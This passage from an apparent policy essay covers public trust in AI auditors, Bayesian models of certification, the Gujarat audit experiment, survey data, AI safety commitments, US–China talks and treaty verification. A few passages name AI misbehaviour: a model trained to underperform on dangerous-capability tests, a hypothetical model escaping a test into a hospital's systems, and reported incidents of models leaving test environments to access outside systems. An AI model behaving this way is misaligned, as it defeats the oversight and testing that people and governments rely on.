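However, the evidence on government is less damaging to the theory than it seems. In Aghion and colleagues' own data, distrust of civil servants barely affected whether people wanted more government responsibility (0.03 points on the ten-point scale). In both studies, people who distrusted officials wanted about as much government involvement or regulation as people who trusted them. This supports the claim that people will accept regulation from a government they distrust, but not that distrust makes them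 want more of it.

The assumption that business is worse than government is probably the theory's weakest point for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally trusted technology companies more than their government, especially in India and South Africa. People in neither country clearly preferred government to firms. Many people there may know technology companies mainly through useful products on their phones, and know the state through slow or corrupt offices. They could want safe AI as much as anyone else and still see no reason to put their government in charge of it.

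## Whose word people accept that an AI system is safe

People who want safe AI but have little faith in their government still need someone to tell them which systems are safe. How much they learn from an auditor's approval depends on what they believed about the system beforehand and whether they think the auditor would have rejected an unsafe one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two.

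### How a passed audit changes belief

Suppose a company offers a medical chatbot in both Halvia and Corvenia, the invented high-trust and low-trust countries. An outside auditor tests whether it is safe, meaning that it gives dangerous advice less often than an agreed limit. The auditor passes 95% of safe chatbots but also 20% of unsafe ones.

A typical Halvian starts out 90% sure that the chatbot is safe, and a typical Corvenian 30% sure. Out of 1,000 chatbots like this one, the Corvenian would expect 300 to be safe. The auditor would pass 285 of those and 140 of the 700 unsafe ones, so the Corvenian would expect 67% of the chatbots that pass (285 of 425) to be safe. The Halvian would expect 98% (855 of 875).

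Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly if we use odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Corvenian's prior odds (the odds before the audit that the system is safe) are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a safe system passes than an unsafe one, here 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds (the odds after the audit) of about 2.04, which is a probability of 67%.

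The audit raises the Corvenian's confidence by 37 percentage points and the Halvian's by only 8, because the Halvian was already fairly confident. So an audit does the most good where people doubt the product, provided they believe the auditor. A second audit that was equally reliable, with errors independent of the first's, would raise the Corvenian's confidence to 91%.

### When people doubt the auditor

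Corvenians have to worry not only about an honest auditor's mistakes but also that the auditor may be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of those it is supposed to check. Suppose the Corvenian thinks there is a 40% chance that the auditor passes everything. For her, a safe chatbot now passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97, and an unsafe one with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.52. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.87, so a pass raises her belief that the chatbot is safe only from 30% to 44%.

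The company might respond by paying for a stricter test. Even if no unsafe chatbot could pass an honest audit, a captured auditor would pass all of them, so an unsafe chatbot would pass with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio would be 0.97 / 0.4, or about 2.4, and her belief that the chatbot is safe would reach 51%.

| Belief before the audit | After a pass from a trusted auditor | After a pass from an auditor with a 40% chance of capture | Same suspicion, but a test no unsafe system can pass |
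|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 44% | 51% |

A stricter test therefore can't make up for a distrusted tester. If people put the chance of capture at c, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/c, whatever the test. Bringing the Corvenian from 30% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 21, so she would have to put the chance of capture below 5%. Halving her suspicion from 40% to 20% would bring her to 53% with the original, imperfect test, slightly higher than a perfect test would at 40% suspicion.

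The audit also makes her trust the auditor less. She expected most chatbots to be unsafe, so a pass makes her suspect that the auditor is captured, and her estimate of that chance rises from 40% to 61%. A Halvian who also started at 40% would rise only to 43%. An assessor can thus lose credibility by approving a product people already believe is dangerous, even if the approval is right.

Corvenians believe a failing result as fully as anyone else would, because a captured auditor in this model never fails anything. When an auditor fails a chatbot, they can be sure the auditor is honest, so they also have reason to believe its next pass. Publishing rejections is therefore an easy way for an honest auditor to gain trust. In practice, though, a corrupt auditor could look strict by rejecting a small company with no connections.

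The table treats belief in the product and belief in the auditor as separate, and a real country can have one without the other. Norwegians, for example, are fairly sceptical of government AI but have high confidence in their institutions. That would put them near the bottom left of the table, where an audit changes a lot of minds. People in a country that is keen on AI but suspicious of officials would be nearer the top middle, and would use the chatbot whether or not anyone audited it.

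All these numbers are invented, and few people calculate like this. Bayes' rule describes how a reasonable person would revise her beliefs, so we can use it to separate a Corvenian's reasonable doubts from prejudice. Someone who stayed at 44% after an audit would not be ignorant or irrational if her estimate of the auditor were correct.

### Several auditors

If one auditor may be captured, a company can hire more. Suppose each has a 40% chance of being captured, independently of the others, and that honest auditors' mistakes are also independent. Each pass then multiplies the Corvenian's odds that the system is safe by 1.87. Five passes make her about as confident as two passes from auditors she trusted would have.

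If the auditors all answer to the same interest, such as one ministry or one dominant customer, there is a 40% chance that all of them pass everything.

| Auditors who all pass the chatbot | Corvenian's belief if capture is independent | Corvenian's belief if all answer to the same interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 60% | 49% |
| 3 | 74% | 49% |
| 5 | 91% | 48% |

When the same interest is behind all the auditors, adding more of them raises the figure by almost nothing. The figure even falls slightly at the end, because five honest auditors would sometimes fail a safe chatbot by mistake, so a unanimous pass looks a little suspicious.

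The main concern, then, is whether the same pressure could corrupt all of the auditors. Five firms that compete for the same company's business are less independent than they look. A university hospital, a consumer organisation and a foreign regulator get their money from different sources, so anyone trying to corrupt all three would need a different method for each. Their tests should differ too, because an unsafe chatbot that passes one set of questions will probably pass a similar set.

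Approval from a critic is stronger evidence of safety than approval from a friend. Suppose a patients' group dislikes medical chatbots so much that it would approve only 60% of safe ones and 5% of unsafe ones. Its standards are unfair to the company, but it is 12 times as likely to approve a safe chatbot as an unsafe one, so its approval alone would raise the Corvenian's confidence that a chatbot is safe from 30% to 84%.

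### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factory pollution rather than AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

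About half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, so auditors gained nothing by pleasing a plant. Technicians repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

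These figures give a rough estimate of how informative a clean report was. If 59 plants in every 100 broke the limit and auditors reported only 7, they must have passed at least 52 of the 59, or 88%. Even if they also passed every plant that met the limit, the likelihood ratio was no more than about 1.14. A clean report would have raised the probability that a plant met the limit only from 41% to 44%, so a resident who ignored the reports would have been only slightly wrong.

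Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied to the 88%, they would have passed about 18% of offending plants, and a clean report would have raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their characters.

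The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties. Honest audits thus reduced the pollution they were meant to measure, and that matters more than any effect on public opinion.

There are three reasons for caution in applying this to AI. First, because the reforms came as a package, the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Second, a technician can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair because they define fairness differently. Third, the study didn't measure whether people living near the plants believed the new reports. If they never heard about the reform, they would have kept distrusting the reports even after the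 reports became trustworthy.

European companies that need outside assessment for an AI system also choose and pay the assessor, although national authorities supervise it. This creates the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's old auditors had, though European assessors may be more reliable because they risk losing their designation. The remedy could also work outside India. A regulator could assign assessors to AI companies at random, pay them from a levy on the industry, and rerun a sample of their tests.

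An assessor can also fail without being captured. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. Its inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the silicone from them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices. In the model's terms, the auditor may have been honest, but the test let through too many unsafe products. Assigning auditors at random would not have helped much, but surprise visits might have, and the EU's newer medical device law requires them.

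### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The model needs an estimate of how likely people think it is that an assessor is captured or incompetent. No international survey measures this directly. The closest is *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), for which Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew interviewed most of them by telephone or in person, which avoids much of the bias of online panels.

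The table gives the percentages who had some or a lot of trust in each.

| Country | Their own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
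| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Median of all 25 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

People usually trusted their own country at least as much as the EU, the US or China, but Greeks, Nigerians and Kenyans trusted all three more than their own country. In Greece, a certificate from the EU, the US or China would persuade more people than a Greek one, by similar margins. In Turkey and India, a foreign certificate would persuade fewer people than a domestic one.

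No regulator had the trust of a majority in every country. A majority trusted the EU in 13 of the 25 countries and China in only four (Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The EU is perhaps the safest single choice, since its lowest score, 26% in Brazil, is higher than the lowest for the US (21% in France) or China (7% in Japan). But in eight countries, including the US, Japan, France and Brazil, a majority trusted none of the four regulators.

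Low trust can reflect uncertainty as well as distrust. In Japan, 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 21% didn't, and 37% weren't sure. In Argentina, only 31% trusted the EU, but 34% weren't sure. Someone who has no opinion of an assessor may be easier to persuade than someone who has decided it is corrupt. The EU may therefore have more room to gain trust in Argentina than in Greece, where 58% distrusted it and only a few were unsure.

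People's answers also depend on what they think they are judging. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% of Britons trusted their country to regulate AI, although only 24% had confidence in the government in the 2022 World Values Survey. The government had changed by 2025, but some of the gap probably comes from people thinking of regulators and civil servants rather than ministers. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI, yet Indians in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference for government over firms as rule-makers. Both results can be right if Indians also trust companies, or if the experiment's online sample missed many of the kinds of people Pew interviewed at home.

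In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 81% of Singaporeans and 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The American figure is 13 points lower than Pew's, perhaps because Ipsos asked about the government and Pew asked about the country. People can trust the regulator and still be uneasy about the technology. In both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Ipsos poll, 58% of Singaporeans said that AI made them anxious, according to ISCA, Singapore's institute of accountants.

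### The 2026 results on China

Pew asked about AI again in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries, but Pew asked the question about regulators in only 12 countries and territories. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, mentions the 12 in its summary, but its headline could leave readers thinking that people worldwide now trust China more than the US or EU to regulate AI.

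The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that, across the seven middle-income countries where people answered the question, a median of 43% trusted China on AI, 35% the US and 34% the EU. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the US or the EU.

That 43% isn't comparable with the 27% from 2025, because the earlier figure included many rich countries where few people trust China. In the nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey, the medians were 50% for the US, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. Compared with those figures, China's score hardly changed and the US score fell by 15 points. Even this comparison is shaky, because none of the five places that trusted China most in 2026 was in the 2025 survey.

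Whatever its size, the change probably has little to do with AI rules. Pew's Moira Fagan, quoted by The News International, linked the results to more favourable views of China in many middle-income countries. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) found that views of the US had worsened and that people in most surveyed countries now saw China more positively. An assessor's credibility abroad can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its work. A certificate signed by an American assessor would have lost some credibility in 2026 even if the American tests had improved.

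### Trust in regulators follows politics

People are much more likely to trust a country or bloc to regulate AI if they view it favourably. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 61% of people in Poland with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't.

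Trust also varies with people's politics. Only 43% of Germans who supported the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. Among Australians, 53% of those on the right trusted the US, compared with 15% of those on the left. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*).

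Age divides opinion about China in particular. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over, so approval from any single authority is unlikely to reassure both groups equally.

A more serious problem for certificates is that people who worry about AI also tend to distrust regulators. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. For the EU, the figures were 62% and 30%. In the model, the concerned Greeks start with a low belief in the product, and they also distrust the tester. An official certificate therefore convinces the enthusiasts, who would probably have used the system anyway, but does little to reassure the people who are concerned.

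Worry about AI may cause distrust of the regulator, rather than the other way round. Someone who thinks nobody can control AI would say she doesn't trust any country to regulate it effectively, even if she thinks her own officials are honest. The Pew question doesn't separate honesty from competence, though they call for different remedies. A suspicion of bribery calls for auditors paid by someone else, while a doubt about competence calls for better tests.

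### Certificates and labels for AI

In the Melbourne/KPMG survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if measures such as reliability monitoring, human accountability, compliance with international standards or independent checks were in place.

This result probably overstates what real certificates can do. It is easy to agree that an independent check would be reassuring, and respondents weren't told who would do the checking. Describing the assessor as "independent" also leaves out the risk of capture, and many Corvenians would doubt that a real assessor was free of that risk. Researchers have to show people a certificate to measure its effect.

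*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A certification label made people more willing to trust and use the AI in both, but more so when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could settle worries about privacy and data protection more easily than worries about how well the AI performed. Perhaps they see privacy as a matter of following rules, which an auditor can check, but think they have to judge performance for themselves.

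*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which seals generally had no effect on people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This is roughly what the Bayesian model predicts, because the same seal is strong evidence to someone who trusts the issuer and almost none to someone who suspects it of approving everything. However, the researchers couldn't assign people's trust in the institution at random, so those who trusted it may have been more willing to believe any reassurance.

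Neither experiment was designed to compare high-trust with low-trust countries. If the second result holds internationally, the average effect of a label would depend on how many people in a country trust its issuer, so a successful trial in Denmark would be weak evidence that the label would work in Romania. A better trial would show people in several countries the same label and test report, with the issuer chosen at random from the national regulator, the EU, a foreign government, a consumer group and a firm hired by the company.

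People also have to understand what a seal certifies. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but understood those seals the least.

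## Checking AI safety commitments between states

Whether a government believes another country's promise about AI depends on trust between the two states, which has little to do with how much either country's people trust strangers. China and Norway both score high in surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted, yet China froze political contacts with Norway for six years after a Norwegian committee gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Brazil has one of the lowest scores in the world, but since the early 1990s Brazil and Argentina, whose military governments once ran competing nuclear programmes, have sent inspectors into each other's nuclear plants.

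Rival states can also check each other's commitments without trusting each other. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checking what left it, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. No current AI commitment gives foreign inspectors that kind of access.

### What companies have promised

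A safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government about how it will limit the dangers of AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the level at which risks from its most capable models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

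Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company sets its own risk limits, with advice from "trusted actors" that may include its home government. The commitments don't name an inspector. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Outsiders can therefore see which companies haven't published one, but it is much harder for them to see whether a company follows its framework.

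The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD has used a questionnaire to collect reports on how companies apply the code, including how they identify risks, protect their models from theft and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so a foreign government learns only what a company is willing to put in writing. The answers are still useful because a false public statement can expose a company to lawsuits, at least where the courts work well.

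Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checking. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the board receives everyone's reports. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

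The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

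The companies will choose their own auditors, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The auditors report to the company's board, so Beijing or Brussels would learn the result only if the company or the US government passed it on. The US government's own checks are also hard to see from abroad. An executive order of June 2026 lets it vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework for these reviews, which foreign governments have even more reason to want (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

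### The network of AI safety institutes

Some governments can test AI for themselves. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched an international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. A year later the network changed its name to one that refers to measurement and evaluation. Its members sometimes test the same model in parallel. In their first joint exercise, on a version of Meta's Llama, small differences in how each institute set up the tests changed the results, which matters for any treaty that would depend on test scores.

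The network can't require companies to hand over their models, and China isn't a member. It mainly helps governments that already trust one another avoid repeating work. A British test result may save the Japanese institute a month of testing, but it would do little to reassure an official in Beijing who suspects that the British looked only for what they wanted to find.

### The US–China talks

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, a few days after their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

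The two governments published separate versions of the agreement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House wrote "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents", which is probably a harmless difference, but neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The US might report it at once, wait until the Chinese notice, or decide that it wasn't serious. None of these would clearly break the agreement.

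On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (speech reposted by ChinaTechNews as *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

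After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the pledge both as involving humans in "any military decisions" and as barring AI from acting on its own in "major military actions". The second version would still let AI shoot down a drone on its own. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. In the same week the US tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

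A pledge to keep a person involved in decisions to use weapons may be the hardest of these promises to check. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a weapon waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting that an operator can change after the inspector leaves. A person who approves fifty targets a minute is also involved, but has little time to judge each one. The pledge could still have some value, since a government that has made it publicly may find it harder to order its forces to break it, and officers may refuse such an order.

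| Commitment | Who promises | Who checks | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, including Chinese ones | Nobody in particular | None |
| Hiroshima reporting (2025) | Companies that choose to report | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers | None |
| White House accord (2026) | Six American companies | An auditor that each company hires | None |
| Network of safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU | The institutes, with companies' cooperation | None |
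| US–China incident channel (2026) | Two governments | Nobody | None |
| US–China pledge on military AI (2026) | Two governments, by Bessent's account | Nobody | None |

### Nuclear safeguards

Countries have much more experience checking promises about nuclear weapons than about AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this promise, and it checks some countries much more often than others.

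The basic arrangement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a country declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect the diversion of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg for plutonium. The goal for how quickly they detect it depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, and is about a month for separated plutonium and a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel.

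This method has a large gap, because a country can leave something out of its declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which countries may accept or decline. Those that accept must also report on things like uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take dust samples that may contain traces of secret enrichment. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not signed it.

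Where both agreements are in force, the IAEA can look for undeclared activity as well as missing material. If it finds no sign of either, it draws what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. It has drawn this conclusion for a little over 70 countries. It can then cut routine inspections, for example by checking spent reactor fuel once a year instead of every three months, and replace some scheduled visits with a smaller number of random ones.

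Norway and Indonesia were among the first countries to qualify for fewer IAEA inspections, in the early 2000s. They are at opposite ends of the World Values Survey question on whether most people can be trusted, but the IAEA did not take that into account. Both countries qualified by opening more of their nuclear activities to view and by having accounts that matched what inspectors found.

Since then the IAEA has developed a "state-level approach", in which it plans inspections for a country as a whole instead of applying the same checklist to every facility. Analysts work out how a country could obtain material for a bomb and concentrate on the most plausible routes. They consider the country's technical capabilities, the agreements it has signed, the competence of its national nuclear accounting authority and its record of cooperation.

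Between 2012 and 2014, Russia and several developing countries objected to the IAEA's practice of tailoring inspections to each country. Two countries with identical reactors could face different numbers of inspections, and critics feared that officials would go easy on friends of the major powers or treat tips from foreign intelligence services as grounds for suspicion. The IAEA replied that it asks the same question about every country under a comprehensive safeguards agreement and requires equally good evidence for the answer. It said that it varies only the inspection effort, for technical reasons and without judging a government's politics.

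This is a good reply if the IAEA applies its criteria honestly, but outsiders can't fully check that because the plans for each country are confidential. It also doesn't answer an older complaint about the treaty itself, that the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers keep their weapons and choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. Under an AI agreement on that model, inspectors would check Kenya thoroughly, while the US and China, which develop the most capable systems, would volunteer a few data centres.

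### How much detection is enough

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. They have to make cheating a bad bet. If *p* is the chance of detection, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating, a country that weighs these up will keep its promise when

*p* × *P* > *G*

Suppose a government gains 10 from breaking an AI treaty and loses 50 if it is caught. Cheating is then a net loss on average once the chance of detection is above 20%. With a penalty of 12, the chance would have to be above 83%. With a penalty of 8, even certain detection wouldn't deter the government, because its gain would still exceed the penalty.

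This version assumes a government that cheats keeps its gain even when caught. If inspectors act early enough to cancel the gain, the government gains 10 only when they miss the violation. Deterrence then requires *p* × *P* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, so *p* must exceed *G* / (*G* + *P*).

| Penalty, if the gain is 10 | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if discovery cancels the gain |
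|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 10% | Over 9% |
| 50 | Over 20% | Over 17% |
| 12 | Over 83% | Over 45% |
| 8 | Impossible | Over 56% |

Early detection matters most when penalties are weak, and it is particularly hard for AI. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run in progress can demand that it stop. After the run finishes, the trained model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives, and nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy.

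The penalty also has to be believable. If other countries would impose a penalty of 50 only one time in five, the expected penalty is 10, and even certain detection won't deter a government that keeps its gain of 10. This is a serious problem with the US and China, which can both veto UN Security Council sanctions. The most realistic penalty either can face from the other is that the other stops complying too. That works only if each government values the other's restraint more than its own freedom to cheat, and a government that expects to win the AI race anyway may not.

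The same arithmetic supports unequal inspection. Inspectors are only one source of detection, alongside satellites, journalists, customs records and employees who talk. If inspectors have a chance *a* of detecting a violation and the other sources, working independently, have a chance *b*, the total is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose a treaty requires a 50% chance of catching a violation. In Halvia, where journalists are free and courts protect employees who report wrongdoing, sources other than inspectors might have a 40% chance of exposing a violation, so inspectors need only about a 17% chance of finding it themselves. In Corvenia, if journalists are afraid and employees stay silent, the other sources might have a 5% chance, and inspectors would need about 47%. Corvenia gets far more inspections than Halvia, but a violation is equally likely to be caught in either country.

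The difference comes from how open the two countries are, which isn't the same as how trusting their people are. A population may have great confidence in its government because it never hears about the scandals. Corvenians who think their ministers are corrupt might be eager to leak documents. A treaty that set inspection levels by opinion polls would therefore badly misjudge some countries and give governments a reason to interfere with the polls.

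### What inspectors could check about AI

Computing power is the easiest thing to check from outside. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Satellite images can show the buildings and their cooling equipment, and independent researchers already use images and public permits to estimate the capacity of the largest data centres. Very few companies can manufacture the chips, so states could also agree to have chips counted at the factory.

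Response times can also help to show where a chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of the sender by cable. Nvidia developed optional software based on this principle in 2025. A government could use this method to check that an exported chip is still roughly where the buyer promised, unless someone has tampered with the chip and moved its secret identification key elsewhere.

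*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to find out what AI chips are being used for. Chips would regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce records of training runs that accounted for the fingerprints. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of a run to check whether the records were genuine.

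Inspectors would need to check few chips to detect a secret training run in a large data centre. If the run uses a share *f* of the chips, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one from the run is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Checking 29 chips gives a 95% chance for a run that uses 10% of the chips, and a run that uses 1% requires 299. The size of the data centre hardly affects these numbers. But the calculation covers only data centres that inspectors know about, a limit that Iraq exploited in nuclear inspections.

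A limit on computing power also weakens over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, then in two years developers could match a model trained at today's limit with an eighth of the computing power. The limit would have to keep falling, and governments used to the old limit would have to agree to each reduction.

Monitoring devices also create a problem that nuclear negotiators know well. The inspected country fears that a device will steal its secrets, and the inspecting country fears that its host has rigged the device. British and Norwegian scientists began working on this problem for nuclear warheads in 2007. They built equipment that examines an object and shows only a green or red light, so the inspector learns whether the object matches a warhead without learning the warhead's design. Both sides had to trust the equipment,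 so both had to help design it. An equivalent for AI would confirm that a data centre had stayed within the agreed limits without revealing the model or its training data.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed ways to check whether states are keeping AI agreements in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They found that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. With several approaches, one might catch a violation that another misses. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

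Test results are easier to obtain but harder to rely on. Safety institutes already test models with the developers' cooperation, but a developer could submit a weaker version than the one it uses. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two would expose the swap, but it wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained its model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Governments may also be reluctant to share the most informative tests, because a good test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon itself contains dangerous information.

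It is hard to check what an incident report leaves out. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, Mascellino notes, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Companies that report such incidents are probably more honest than those that never do, though the latter may just have had fewer. A government takes a risk if it conceals an incident that harmed somebody abroad, because the victim may notice, but it takes almost no risk if the incident stayed inside a laboratory.

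| What to check | Method | Maturity | Reliance on the inspected country's own institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | In use by researchers | Low |
| Number and location of chips | Factory and customs records, response times | Partly in use | Moderate; low for response times if the chip is secure |
| Training runs | Fingerprints on chips, monitoring devices | Research and prototypes | Low in principle, but needs access to sites |
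| Test results | Joint tests by safety institutes | In use among friendly countries | Moderate; the developer supplies the model |
| Conduct inside companies | Interviews, whistleblowers | Familiar from other fields | High; courts must protect those who talk |
| Incidents | Reports through a channel | Agreed, but without public rules | High, unless there are victims abroad |

The verification methods that governments could use now either reveal little about what an AI system can do or depend on the honesty of the country being inspected. Methods that would avoid both problems are mostly still proposals. For the next few years, rival states could therefore check commitments about large data centres with some confidence, but they would largely have to trust each other's promises about testing and incidents.

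### Public opinion on foreign powers and military AI

Governments form their own judgments of each other, but voters can make a treaty easier or harder to ratify. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the US, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents said how much they trusted China, Russia and the US to behave responsibly in the world. They also rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), ranging from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

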